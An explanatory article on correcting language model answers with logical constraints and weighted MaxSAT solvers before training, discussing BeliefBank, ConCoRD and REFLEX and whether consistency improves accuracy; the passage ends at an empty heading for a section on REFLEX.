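# Correcting a language model's answers with logical constraints before training, and whether coherence tracks truth

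## What does it mean to correct a model's answers with logic before training?

A researcher asks a language model many related questions, and a program finds answers that contradict one another and changes or drops some of them. The researcher then trains the model further on the answers that remain. This is a proposed substitute for training on examples with known answers, which cost money because someone has to write or check them. Whether it helps depends on whether consistent answers are also more often true, which logic alone does not guarantee.

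In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) asked Macaw, a question-answering model, thousands of yes/no questions about animals and plants. Macaw answered yes to a pine being a tree, a plant and a vertebrate. No plant is a vertebrate, so at least one of these answers is wrong, and anyone who knows that rule can tell without looking up pines.

Each such answer is a *belief*, which Kassner and colleagues write as a triple of a statement, the model's true/false answer, and a *confidence* between 0 and 1 that measures the strength of the answer, for example ("a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9). Calling the answer a belief doesn't imply anything about inner mental states. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a similar behavioural definition, in which a model believes whatever it consistently outputs when asked directly.

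A *label* is the true/false value given to a statement in a training example. A *gold label* comes from a benchmark or a trusted annotator, and researchers treat it as correct when they measure accuracy. For example, Macaw answers that "a pine is a vertebrate" is true, but the gold label is false. Most of the reference labels in *BeliefBank* are somewhat less reliable than gold labels. The researchers labeled only the starting facts about each animal or plant by hand and used logical rules to derive the rest. They call the result "silver" because the rules have exceptions. The repair enforces those same rules, so a gain in accuracy on this dataset partly reflects closer agreement with the rules.

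One can measure a model's confidence by the probability it gives to "yes" as its first word, or by asking it to state a number. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) used both methods with Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, and the results erred in opposite directions on the same questions. *Maieutic Prompting* (2022) measures the strength of a belief using both a statement and its negation. The formula is (a − b)/(a + b), where a is the probability of "true" for the statement and b is the probability of "true" for its negation, so the strength is zero when the two probabilities are equal.

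### The four constraints

A *constraint* is a rule that links the labels of two or more statements. Four kinds are most common in this field. Negation requires a statement and its denial to have opposite labels. Entailment requires the second statement to be labeled true if the first is. Mutual exclusion allows at most one of two statements to be labeled true, and paraphrase requires two wordings of the same claim to have the same label. In the formulas below, L(s) is 1 if statement s is labeled true and 0 if it is labeled false, and P(s) is the model's probability that s is true.

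| Constraint | Example | Rule for labels | Rule for probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "A pine is a plant" / "A pine is not a plant" | L(s) + L(not s) = 1 | P(s) + P(not s) = 1 |
| Entailment | "A pine is a tree" → "A pine is a plant" | L(s) ≤ L(t) | P(s) ≤ P(t) |
| Mutual exclusion | "A pine is a plant" / "A pine is a vertebrate" | L(s) + L(t) ≤ 1 | P(s) + P(t) ≤ 1 |
| Paraphrase | "Are eagles birds?" / "Is an eagle a type of bird?" | L(s) = L(t) | P(s) = P(t) |

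Mutual exclusion is weaker than negation because both statements may be false. For example, a rock is neither a plant nor a vertebrate. In practice, mutual exclusion becomes two one-way rules, "if X is a plant, X is not a vertebrate" and "if X is a vertebrate, X is not a plant". A set of labels is *consistent* if it violates none of the constraints that someone checked. It is *coherent* if it is consistent and its members also support or predict one another.

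### From answers to training labels

The process has four steps. First, the researcher puts each statement to the model as a yes/no question and records its answer and confidence. Second, either people write the constraints by hand or a second model proposes them by judging whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. Third, in the *repair*, a program changes or drops labels until the set is consistent, or as close to consistent as the constraints allow. A single change from true to false or back is called a *flip*. In the pine example, the program rejected "a pine is a vertebrate" because rejecting "a pine is a plant" would have created new contradictions, including one with "a pine is a tree". Fourth, training shifts the model's weights towards the repaired labels, which serve as the right answers.

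*BeliefBank* stores its repaired answers in an external memory and never trains Macaw on them, so its results show how good the repaired answers are but not what a model would learn from them. Other methods also correct answers only when the model is used. In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) asked small models for the probability of a claim and, separately, of its complement, then averaged the first number with one minus the second. Reports of 0.7 and 0.5 become 0.6 and 0.4. The corrected probabilities always sum to one, but when the researchers fed them back into a simulation over several rounds, the average ended up more accurate than the better of the two original wordings for only one model in three.

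Another family of methods retrains the model without writing down corrected labels. It adds a penalty for inconsistency to the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. A simple version is λ × (P(s) + P(not s) − 1)², where λ sets how much the penalty counts. *From Drift to Coherence* adds a self-consistency loss during fine-tuning, and Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, use an objective that requires a larger shift under negation where the original answer was more confident. The simple penalty doesn't determine which of two conflicting answers is wrong, and a model can reduce it to zero by assigning every statement a probability of 0.5. By contrast, a person can read corrected labels and compare them with gold labels before training starts.

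Logical consistency also differs from agreement among repeated samples of one question. If Macaw is asked twenty times whether a pine is a vertebrate and says yes every time, its answer is stable, and the contradiction appears only when that answer is compared with its answer to the question about plants. Li and colleagues measured both quantities on Qwen3.8-27B. Its first-word probabilities moved by 0.005 on average when the same question was repeated, while the sum of its probabilities for a statement and its negation was off from one by 0.293. A majority vote over repeated samples would not correct that kind of error. Stable answers are still more likely to be correct. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) made neutral changes to the context of tasks, across 26 models and six benchmarks, and found this for the answers that shifted less.

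### Measuring violations, and why zero is not enough

Most rules in a large collection have no bearing on a given case. "If X is a bird, X has wings" cannot fail for a pine unless the model accepts that a pine is a bird. Kassner and colleagues therefore count only the rules whose condition, the "if" part, the model accepts:

violation rate τ = (rules whose condition the model accepts and whose conclusion it rejects) / (rules whose condition the model accepts)

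Consistency is 1 − τ. Macaw's unrepaired answers were 72.5% consistent at the end of the test, so they violated more than a quarter of the applicable rules. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* also requires the model to accept the rule itself, not just its condition, before an entailment counts as a test. Without that requirement, the score can count disagreement with a rule as inconsistency. For example, a model that denies that all birds have wings can describe a wingless bird without contradicting itself.

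The rate doesn't penalize a model that answers "no" to every positive statement, because such a model never accepts a rule's condition and so never violates a rule. Kassner and colleagues added backward rules, such as "if X has a tail, X is a dog or a cat or …", to make their solver less likely to return that solution.

Three statements about the pine are enough to show how consistency differs from accuracy, given the rules "a tree is a plant", "a plant is not a vertebrate" and "a vertebrate is not a plant".

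| Tree | Plant | Vertebrate | Rules violated / applicable | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 2 / 3 | 2 of 3 |
| true | true | false | 0 / 2 | 3 of 3 |
| false | true | false | 0 / 1 | 2 of 3 |
| false | false | false | 0 / 0 | 1 of 3 |
| false | false | true | 0 / 1 | 0 of 3 |

The top row shows Macaw's own answers. Of the eight possible labelings, the four below the top row are consistent, and one of those four is fully correct. The bottom row gets every answer wrong, so a repair that ended there would have removed every contradiction but also every correct answer.

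Statements are logically independent if every combination of true and false among them is possible. For n such statements, all 2ⁿ labelings are consistent but only one is correct, so for twenty statements the correct labeling is one of 1,048,576. Asking about the twenty negations as well doesn't reduce that number, because in a consistent labeling each statement's label determines the label of its negation. Rules that link the statements do reduce it, as they did from eight to four in the pine example, but several consistent labelings usually remain. The model's own answers and confidences determine which of these is chosen, so logic can improve some answers only if others are already accurate.

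The same is true of probabilities. Imel and Qi point out that a model that assigns every claim a probability of 0.5 is perfectly consistent under negation, but its answers give no information about which claims are true.

### How inconsistent recent models are

Macaw dates from 2021, but the problem persists on negation, at least in the models researchers tested in 2026. Li and colleagues took 160 items, each with three possible classifications, exactly one of them correct. For each classification, they asked whether it was correct and, separately, whether it was incorrect. Going by its first-word probabilities, Qwen3.8-27B rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. Going by its stated probabilities, it put both on the same side of 0.5 in 57 pairs, mostly by accepting both. For this model and these questions, a repair based on first-word probabilities would mostly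 change a "no" to a "yes", while one based on stated probabilities would mostly change a "yes" to a "no". The figures do not apply to every current system, because Li and colleagues had switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, and they cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 met the negation rule almost perfectly.

Language models handle rewording better than negation. In controlled tests by Imel and Qi on three open models of three to four billion parameters, the gap between a claim and its complement was two to ten times the change that a paraphrase produced. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 29 models. Accuracy was 67.6% to 71.4% across five affirmative question forms and 29.2% to 58.4% across negated forms. For both Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, it fell by at least 60 points on questions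 worded "does it not follow".

Models show the same weakness on open questions, where they give free answers instead of true/false labels. Yoon and colleagues asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then the same questions with "not" added. When the first answer was correct, the models repeated it for the negated question 37% to 71% of the time (52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5). They repeated answers more often when they were more confident. The fault seems to lie in how the models process "not", since they know that the capital is Madrid. A repair program receives only the two conflicting answers, so it can't distinguish this fault from a lack of knowledge.

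Two further studies go beyond the four constraints. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested whether seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, revise probabilities as Bayes' rule requires. They measured a model's probability that a patient had diabetes after showing it part of the patient's record (p), and again after revealing the rest (E). They also had the model estimate how likely E would be with diabetes (a) and without it (b). By Bayes' rule, the new probability should have been ap / (ap + b(1 − p)). The mean squared difference between this value and the model's new probability was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and 0.11 to 0.25 for the others. The square roots of these figures give typical errors of 24 to 50 percentage points. For every model except GPT-4o, the probability given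 after the full record predicted the diagnosis worse than the one given after the first part.

The same team had the models bet on open forecasting questions. Each model backed the side favoured by its own stated or measured probability at most 79% of the time, although GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly on a simple coin toss. In a third test, the team told each model that its answer was wrong and checked whether it defended confident answers more often than doubtful ones. On a scale from −1 to +1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44 and GPT-4o mini 0.88, even though Gemini's accuracy on the underlying questions was 77% and GPT-4o mini's was 55%, so high accuracy does not guarantee coherence.

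The study found some relation between consistency and accuracy. Ranking the seven models by agreement with Bayes' rule gave almost the same order as ranking them by diagnostic performance, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Correlations with accuracy ranged from 0.11 to 0.64 for betting and from 0.24 to 0.55 for defending answers. Seven models on one medical dataset are weak evidence for a general law, and a correlation between models does not establish that making one model more consistent would make it more accurate.

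Accuracy also makes consistency hard to measure, because a model that knows all the answers will look consistent whether or not it connects them. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct. The model may choose any option, and the test is whether its belief stays the same as the conversation goes on. Larger size alone did not improve the result. Further training on code and mathematics did, but the models with that training also made more logical errors, so one kind of consistency can improve while another gets worse.

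## How does a MaxSAT solver choose which answers to change?

Only one of the four consistent labelings of the pine statements is correct, so a repair program needs a way to choose between them. Most programs assign a penalty for each changed answer and each broken rule, then look for the labels with the lowest total. The penalty for changing an answer is larger if the model was more confident in it. Computer scientists call this problem weighted *maximum satisfiability*, or weighted MaxSAT, and existing software can solve it.

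### Answers and rules as weighted clauses

MaxSAT treats each statement as a variable that is either true or false. A *literal* is a variable or its negation. A *clause* is a list of literals joined by "or", so a labeling satisfies the clause if it makes at least one of them true. *Advances in Maximum Satisfiability* (Berg, Järvisalo and Martins, 2020) defines the basic task as finding the labeling that satisfies the most clauses. In the weighted version, each clause has a weight, and the task is to maximize the total weight of satisfied clauses. This is the same as minimizing the total weight of broken clauses, because the two totals have a fixed sum.

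Each of the model's answers becomes a clause with one literal. If Macaw accepts "a poodle is a dog" with confidence 0.9, the clause is "dog", its weight is 0.9, and any labeling that makes the statement false pays 0.9. A "no" would give the clause "not dog". Rules need a small rewording. "If s then t" fails only when s is true and t is false, so it means the same as "not s, or t". All four constraints fit this form:

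| Constraint | Clauses |
|---|---|
| Negation (n is the denial of s) | (s or n), (not s or not n) |
| Entailment (s → t) | (not s or t) |
| Mutual exclusion of s and t | (not s or not t) |
| Paraphrase (s and t mean the same) | (not s or t), (s or not t) |

*BeliefBank* uses two one-way rules for each exclusion. Both rules translate into the same clause, so a solver given both applies the penalty twice when that clause is broken.

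Clauses can be hard or soft. A labeling must satisfy every hard clause, but it may break a soft one for a penalty equal to that clause's weight. In the standard input format that Berg and colleagues describe, a hard clause has a weight larger than all the soft weights together, so breaking it is worse than breaking every soft clause. The model's answers must be soft, or the solver could not change any of them. Rules can be hard or soft, and Kassner and colleagues made theirs soft because a rule such as "a dog has a tail" has exceptions.

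### The pine example in numbers

Suppose a model accepts "a pine is a tree" with confidence 0.95, "a pine is a plant" with 0.9 and "a pine is a vertebrate" with 0.7. There are two rules, each with a weight of 1.0: a tree is a plant, and nothing is both a plant and a vertebrate. The eight possible labelings have these costs:

| Tree | Plant | Vertebrate | Changed answers | Broken rules | Total cost |
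|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| true | true | false | 0.7 | 0 | **0.7** |
| true | false | true | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| true | false | false | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| false | true | true | 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.95 |
| false | true | false | 1.65 | 0 | 1.65 |
| false | false | true | 1.85 | 0 | 1.85 |
| false | false | false | 2.55 | 0 | 2.55 |

The solver flips "vertebrate", for a penalty of 0.7. It picks the repair with the lowest total penalty, which may not involve flipping the answer with the lowest confidence. If the confidence in "plant" were 0.5, rejecting it would still add a penalty of at least 1.45, because the solver would also have to reject "tree" or break the rule that connects them. In *Language Models with Rationality* (2023), Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues give an example from REFLEX, a later system of theirs. A model accepted both "giraffes give live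 birth" and "spiders give live birth", and it was more confident about the spiders. After REFLEX added the model's answers to related statements, the repair with the lowest penalty was to flip the answer about spiders.

Leaving all three answers about the pine unchanged breaks the exclusion rule and incurs a penalty of 1.0, the rule's weight. If the rule's weight were only 0.5, this option would have the lowest penalty and the solver would keep the contradiction. Repairing answers with soft rules therefore doesn't guarantee consistency.

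Forty statements have more than a trillion possible labelings, too many to list. A solver can instead prove that a solution is optimal by finding clauses that conflict. No labeling satisfies "plant", "vertebrate" and the exclusion rule together, so every labeling breaks at least one of them and has a penalty of at least 0.7. The second row's penalty is exactly 0.7, so no labeling has a lower one. Many solvers build such lower bounds from a large number of conflicts. Berg and colleagues show a run that took 1.3 seconds on a problem with 18,169 variables and 112,632 clauses. Computer scientists know of no method that is fast on every MaxSAT problem, so others of that size may take much longer.

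Language models are less reliable at this kind of search. In *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability*, Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to schedule six jobs, and it scheduled one job ahead of another that had to come first. When GPT-5.5 instead wrote the problem as clauses for a solver, the solver found an optimal schedule. The solver guarantees an optimal answer only for the clauses it receives. If a rule about plants is false, the solver still finds the lowest-weight set of changes that obeys it.

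### Why the weights should be log-odds

The cheapest labeling is also the most probable one under certain assumptions. Suppose that answer i is correct with probability pᵢ, that errors are independent of one another, and that the rules are hard and have no exceptions. Let F be the set of answers that a labeling flips. Before anyone takes the rules into account, the probability of that labeling is

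P(F) = ∏ pᵢ (answers kept) × ∏ (1 − pᵢ) (answers in F)

which equals

P(F) = ∏ pᵢ (all answers) × ∏ (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ (answers in F)

The first product in the second line is the same for every labeling. The rules then exclude the inconsistent labelings and scale up the probabilities of the rest by a common factor, which doesn't change their order. Taking logarithms gives

log P(F) = constant − Σ log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) (answers in F)

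The ratio p/(1 − p) is the odds that an answer is correct, and its logarithm is the *log-odds*. The most probable consistent labeling is therefore the one with the smallest sum of log-odds over the flipped answers. A MaxSAT solver finds this labeling if each answer's weight is its log-odds. *Using Weighted MAX-SAT Engines to Solve MPE* (Park, 2002) shows how to turn the more general problem of finding a most probable explanation (MPE) into weighted MaxSAT. *A Dynamic Approach to MPE and Weighted MAX-SAT* (Sang, Beame and Kautz, 2007) uses the same conversion from a product of probabilities to a sum of log-odds.

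For the pine, the four consistent labelings come out as follows, with natural logarithms:

| Flipped answers | Sum of log-odds | Probability before the rules | Probability given the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertebrate | 0.85 | 0.2565 | 93.3% |
| Tree, vertebrate | 3.79 | 0.0135 | 4.9% |
| Tree, plant | 5.14 | 0.0035 | 1.3% |
| All three | 5.99 | 0.0015 | 0.5% |

Weighting answers by raw confidence instead of log-odds gives the same choice here, but not always. Suppose the rules force the program to change either one answer at 0.95 or two answers at 0.6. With raw confidences, the total weights are 0.95 and 1.2, so the solver changes the single confident answer. With log-odds, they are 2.94 and 0.81, so it changes the two doubtful ones. The probabilities support the second choice. The chance that only the confident answer is wrong is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018, and the chance that only the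 two doubtful ones are wrong is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152, more than eight times as high.

Both *BeliefBank* and REFLEX use confidences between 0 and 1 as weights. *BeliefBank* multiplies Macaw's confidences by a tuned number λ. This changes the balance between answers and rules, but it can't change the comparison above, because 0.95λ is always less than 1.2λ. In REFLEX, the probability of a labeling is proportional to e^(−cost), where the cost of going against an answer is its confidence. Taken literally, this gives an answer with the maximum confidence of 1 only a 73% chance of being correct. REFLEX first rescales the model's scores because they cluster near 0 and 1, but the rescaled confidences still can't exceed 1.

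Log-odds have the opposite weakness, because they grow without limit as confidence approaches 1. An answer at 0.999 has log-odds of 6.91, slightly more than the total for seventeen answers at 0.6. If a false answer has confidence 0.999, the solver may change seventeen correct answers at 0.6 to keep it. Log-odds are better only if the confidences are roughly accurate, so that, for example, about nine in ten answers at 0.9 are correct. The derivation also assumes that errors are independent, which is unrealistic if one misconception produces several wrong answers.

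Soft rules need weights on the same scale as the answers' weights. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) treats a set of weighted formulas as a log-linear model, in which breaking a formula of weight w makes a labeling e^w times less probable, other things being equal. If a researcher converts the answers' probabilities to log-odds but leaves a rule's weight at 1.0, a single answer with probability 0.75 (log-odds 1.10) outweighs the rule.

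Even with perfect weights, the most probable overall labeling can contain individual labels that are probably wrong. Suppose exactly one of three statements is true, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The solver labels the first one true, although it has a 60% chance of being false. *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques* (Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia, 2024) distinguishes finding the best assignment from computing the total probability of all assignments that satisfy a formula. The second calculation would give the chance that each label is correct, which is useful to someone who wants to train only on reliable labels.

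### The BeliefBank experiment

*BeliefBank* was the first test of this kind of repair on a language model's answers. Kassner and colleagues used 12,525 labeled statements about 85 animals and plants, and 2,612 rules taken from existing databases and partly checked by hand. Of these rules, 1,836 were implications and the other 776 were 388 exclusions, each counted in both directions. The language model Macaw answered the questions in ten batches, and after each batch Z3, a general-purpose constraint solver, repaired all the answers so far.

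Most of the statements were false, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored well on plain accuracy. Kassner and colleagues therefore measured F1 on the true statements. It combines *precision*, the share of accepted statements that are true, with *recall*, the share of true statements that the model accepts:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They also tested *feedback*, which puts three stored answers about an animal or plant into the prompt before the next question about it. For example, Macaw said that swallows have gills, but it said they don't when the prompt included "Swallows are not fish." After the last batch, the results were:

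| Method | F1 | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Feedback with random answers on the same topic | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| Feedback with the most relevant answers | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| Solver and relevant feedback | 86.6 | 97.0 |

The solver raised F1 by 16.5 points, and relevant feedback added only another 0.8. Only the stored labels improved. The researchers did not retrain Macaw, and the F1 of its raw answers stayed between 69.0 and 70.0 throughout.

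Consistency and accuracy did not rise together. After the first batch, the solver had raised consistency to 98.2%, but F1 was only 72.3, about three points above Macaw's own. Over the next nine batches, F1 rose to 85.8 while consistency fell slightly. The additional answers about each animal probably raised F1 by giving the solver more evidence about which side of a contradiction was wrong. Random feedback raised F1 by 8.5 points without making the answers more consistent.

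### Why the solver helped so much

Macaw's errors were mostly false statements it accepted, which these rules catch easily. Its recall was about 98% and its precision about 54%, so for every 100 true statements, it accepted about 98, along with about 83 false ones such as "a poodle is a bathroom". A false "yes" violates an exclusion rule whenever the model also accepts the correct category. Because Macaw accepted almost every true statement, other correct answers usually supported the correct category, as "tree" supported "plant".

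The same rules would help much less with a model that wrongly says "no". An exclusion forbids accepting two statements together, so rejecting one of them never violates it. Only other constraints, such as entailments and negations, can expose a false "no". Newer models do make this error. For example, Qwen3.8-27B often rejected both a statement and its negation, according to its first-word probabilities.

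The repair also needed labeled data. Kassner and colleagues chose the rule weights with a grid search on 1,072 labeled facts about seven entities, keeping the values that gave the highest F1 after the repair. That is few compared with the 12,525 labels in the full dataset, but a researcher with no labels would have to guess the weights. The search set only two values, one for forward implications and exclusions and one for backward rules, so a rule with many exceptions counted as much as one with none. *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), an earlier draft that they have since marked obsolete, weighted each rule separately. Three crowd workers rated how often each rule holds, from "never" to "always", and the researchers rescaled the ratings to match the model's confidences.

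The "silver" test labels can also reward a wrong repair. For a breed of dog with no tail, the rule "a dog has a tail" would produce the label "has a tail", and a solver that changed Macaw's correct "no" to "yes" would score higher. The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from cases like this.

The results for REFLEX are less favourable. It uses rules that a language model generates itself, with more than 350 statements and 80 constraints per question on average. Kassner and colleagues report that it raised consistency by 8 to 11 percentage points on three sets of science questions without harming the accuracy of the final answers, but they don't claim that accuracy improved. The model, questions and measures all differ from those in *BeliefBank*, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. The REFLEX results do show that a solver can remove many contradictions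 without making the answers more accurate overall.

### When the solver flips a correct answer

Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver changed this to "a rat is a cat". Macaw had also answered that rats catch mice and have tails, and several weak rules linked those properties to cats. Together, these rules outweighed Macaw's original answer and a strong rule that rats are not felines. For example, breaking four rules weighted 0.5 each would add a penalty of 2.0, while changing an answer weighted 0.9 and breaking one rule weighted 1.0 would add only 1.9.

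The weak rules were probably backward ones such as "if X has a tail, X is a dog or a cat or …". If the lists in these rules omit rats, labeling a rat a cat satisfies several rules at once. The sum counts each rule as separate evidence, although having a tail is weak evidence of being a cat because many animals have one. Kassner and colleagues conclude that, even after tuning, the repair is sensitive to the number of rules as well as their weights. Such a flip is worse for training than an ordinary contradiction because it replaces a correct label with a false one that no longer conflicts with related answers.

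One alternative is to drop the answers that the solver would flip. In the pine example, the researcher would train on "tree" and "plant" and leave out "vertebrate". This loses a useful example when the flip is right, but it doesn't add a false label when the flip is wrong. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) takes this approach and looks for the largest consistent set of claims. Finding the fewest claims to delete is a *hitting-set problem*, where the goal is to choose the smallest group that includes at least one claim from every conflict. The pine has two conflicts, plant with vertebrate and tree with vertebrate, so deleting "vertebrate" resolves both. The paper uses a language model to check whether claims are consistent, and those checks can be wrong too.

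*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a repair that changes as little as possible each time a new answer contradicts earlier ones. A solver finds the conflicting claims, and a language model then proposes either a new label (possibly "unknown") or a weaker version of the claim. The program accepts the proposal only if the solver finds the result consistent, and it withdraws earlier answers only if changing the latest one doesn't work. This takes less computation than repairing the whole set again, but the result can depend on the order of the questions. If the model had first said that a pine is a vertebrate and then that it is a plant, the program would start by trying to change the second answer, which is correct.

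## Where do the constraints come from, and how often are they wrong?

The pine repair relied on the rule that no plant is a vertebrate. Researchers have obtained such rules in three ways. The rules in *BeliefBank* came from databases that people had checked. ConCoRD, the method in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022), uses a second model to compare answers in pairs. In REFLEX, the language model that answers the questions also states the rules.

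| Source of rules | System | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databases and people | *BeliefBank* | Hand checking for each new subject | Exceptions to the rules |
| A second model that compares answers | ConCoRD | One comparison for every pair | False alarms |
| The answering model itself | REFLEX | Hundreds of extra queries per question | Missing rules, and errors shared with the answers |

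### Rules that people check

For *BeliefBank*, Kassner and colleagues started from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts. They chose 121 common concepts, such as "mammal", and avoided ambiguous words such as "bat". They turned entries like (dog, has, tail) into rules like "if X is a dog, X has a tail", then removed false ones by hand. For rules that one category excludes another, they assumed that categories listed side by side in a taxonomy never overlap. This is true of birds and fish, but a taxonomy that listed "pet" and "mammal" side by side under "animal" would wrongly imply that a dog can't be both.

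### ConCoRD: rules from a second model

ConCoRD stands for Consistency Correction through Relation Detection. It relies on *natural language inference* (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Trained NLI models already existed, so nobody had to write rules. The method has five steps:

1. The question-answering model gives one or more candidate answers to each question, with a probability for each.
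2. A converter, which is another language model, turns each question and candidate into a statement. "What is the capital of Georgia?" and "Tbilisi" become "Tbilisi is the capital of Georgia."
3. An NLI model reads the statements in pairs. For each pair it gives the most likely relation (entailment, contradiction, equivalence or none) and a probability. The program drops relations with a probability below a threshold, λ.
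4. The program combines everything in a *factor graph*, which expresses the score of a full set of answers as a product of terms, each involving only a few answers.
5. A MaxSAT solver searches for the set of answers with the highest score.

ConCoRD's factor graph has two main kinds of terms. A unary term covers one candidate and equals p/(1 − p) if the program selects that candidate and 1 if it doesn't, where p is the candidate's probability. ConCoRD therefore weights answers by their log-odds, unlike *BeliefBank* and REFLEX. A pairwise term covers two candidates and equals 1 if they respect the relation that the NLI model found and 1 − q if they break it, where q is the NLI model's probability for that relation. When a question has several candidates, the program must select exactly one.

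Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose top answer is "Tbilisi" for the capital of both Afghanistan and Georgia. Suppose its probabilities are 0.6 for Tbilisi and 0.4 for Kabul when asked about Afghanistan, and 0.9 for Tbilisi and 0.1 for Atlanta when asked about Georgia. Suppose also that the NLI model gives a probability of 0.95 that the two Tbilisi statements contradict each other.

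| Afghanistan | Georgia | Unary terms | Pairwise term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tbilisi | Tbilisi | 1.5 × 9 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| Kabul | Tbilisi | 0.67 × 9 | 1 | **6.0** |
| Tbilisi | Atlanta | 1.5 × 0.11 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Kabul | Atlanta | 0.67 × 0.11 | 1 | 0.07 |

The solver changes the first answer to Kabul. Without the pairwise term, the top row would have scored 13.5 and won.

A solver can satisfy every entailment rule ("if s then t") by rejecting s. Suppose s entails ten statements, the model accepts nine of them, and q is 0.9 for each rule. Accepting s breaks one rule and multiplies the score by 0.1, while rejecting s breaks none, so only the unary term can lower the score. One doubtful consequence can therefore outweigh nine accepted ones. Mitchell and colleagues changed each rule's term so that it equals 1 only if both statements are true. It is still 1 − q if the rule is broken,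 and √(1 − q) otherwise. Rejecting s now multiplies the score by (√0.1)¹⁰, or 0.00001, so the solver will usually keep s.

This correction raised F1 in five of the six model combinations tested, with the largest gain for Macaw-3B (three billion parameters), from 88.6 to 93.1. It can also leave a false statement in place when most of its consequences are true. For example, "A whale is a fish" correctly implies that a whale swims, lives in water and has a tail.

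### What ConCoRD achieved

Mitchell and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. They did not retrain the question-answering models, so the gains come only from correcting the models' answers. The last column shows the score from always picking the best available candidate.

| Task | Model | Measure | Model alone | ConCoRD | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BeliefBank* | Macaw-Large | F1 | 83.1 | 91.4 | – |
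| | Macaw-3B | F1 | 85.5 | 93.1 | – |
| Questions about images | LXMERT | Accuracy (%) | 65.6 | 70.6 | 82.4 |
| | ViLT | Accuracy (%) | 78.4 | 80.4 | 88.2 |
| Natural Questions | T5-Small | Word-overlap F1 | 20.7 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| | T5-Large | Word-overlap F1 | 31.4 | 32.8 | 39.3 |
| | T5-3B | Word-overlap F1 | 33.2 | 35.1 | 42.3 |

On the *BeliefBank* questions, consistency rose from 83.5% to 92.0% for Macaw-Large and from 87.1% to 94.7% for Macaw-3B. The image task grouped related questions about one picture, such as "What color is the horse?" and "Is the horse brown?" The share of groups with every answer correct rose by 4.9 points for LXMERT and 5.9 for ViLT. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the program received a sentence from a document that contained the answer and treated it as true, so the gain came from outside evidence rather than from comparing the model's own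 answers.

Surprisingly, the same solver did worse with the hand-built *BeliefBank* rules than with the NLI model's rules. With the hand-built rules, F1 was only 86.2 for Macaw-Large and 90.5 for Macaw-3B, although consistency was similar. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that detecting and filtering relations may work better than sticking rigidly to fixed rules. Another possible reason is that the NLI model contributes knowledge of its own. "A sparrow is a bird" and "a sparrow has no feet" conflict only for a reader who knows that birds have feet. An NLI model that flags this pair is partly supplying facts, so the gain may not come from logic alone. The comparison is also flawed because the converter's training data included half of the *BeliefBank* facts with their correct answers, which may have indirectly helped ConCoRD.

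Macaw-3B's F1 was 89.2, 91.8 or 93.1 depending on which of three NLI models was used, a gain of 3.7 to 7.6 points over Macaw-3B alone. The NLI model with the lowest score on this task had the highest score on Natural Questions. The type of relation also mattered. Using only entailments, Macaw-Large scored 82.7, slightly worse than with no correction, while Macaw-3B scored 91.7. Using only contradictions, Macaw-Large scored 89.2 and Macaw-3B scored 86.5.

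Mitchell and colleagues also needed labeled data to set λ and a second number, β, which balances the answers against the relations. The program raises the unary terms to the power β and the pairwise terms to the power 1 − β. The best β was 0.80 for Macaw-3B and 0.07 for T5-3B, so the weight of a relation relative to an answer, (1 − β)/β, was more than fifty times as large for T5-3B as for Macaw-3B.

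For someone who plans to train on the results, the most useful figures are the counts of good and bad flips:

| Task and model | Good flips | Bad flips | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BeliefBank*, Macaw-3B | 723 | 277 | 28% |
| Images, LXMERT | 576 | 238 | 29% |
| Natural Questions, T5-3B | 168 | 69 | 29% |

These changes had a positive net effect in all three tasks, but nearly three in ten made the answer worse. On *BeliefBank*, they added a net 446 correct labels out of about 12,600, which raised plain accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, less than half the gain in F1.

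### REFLEX: rules from the model itself

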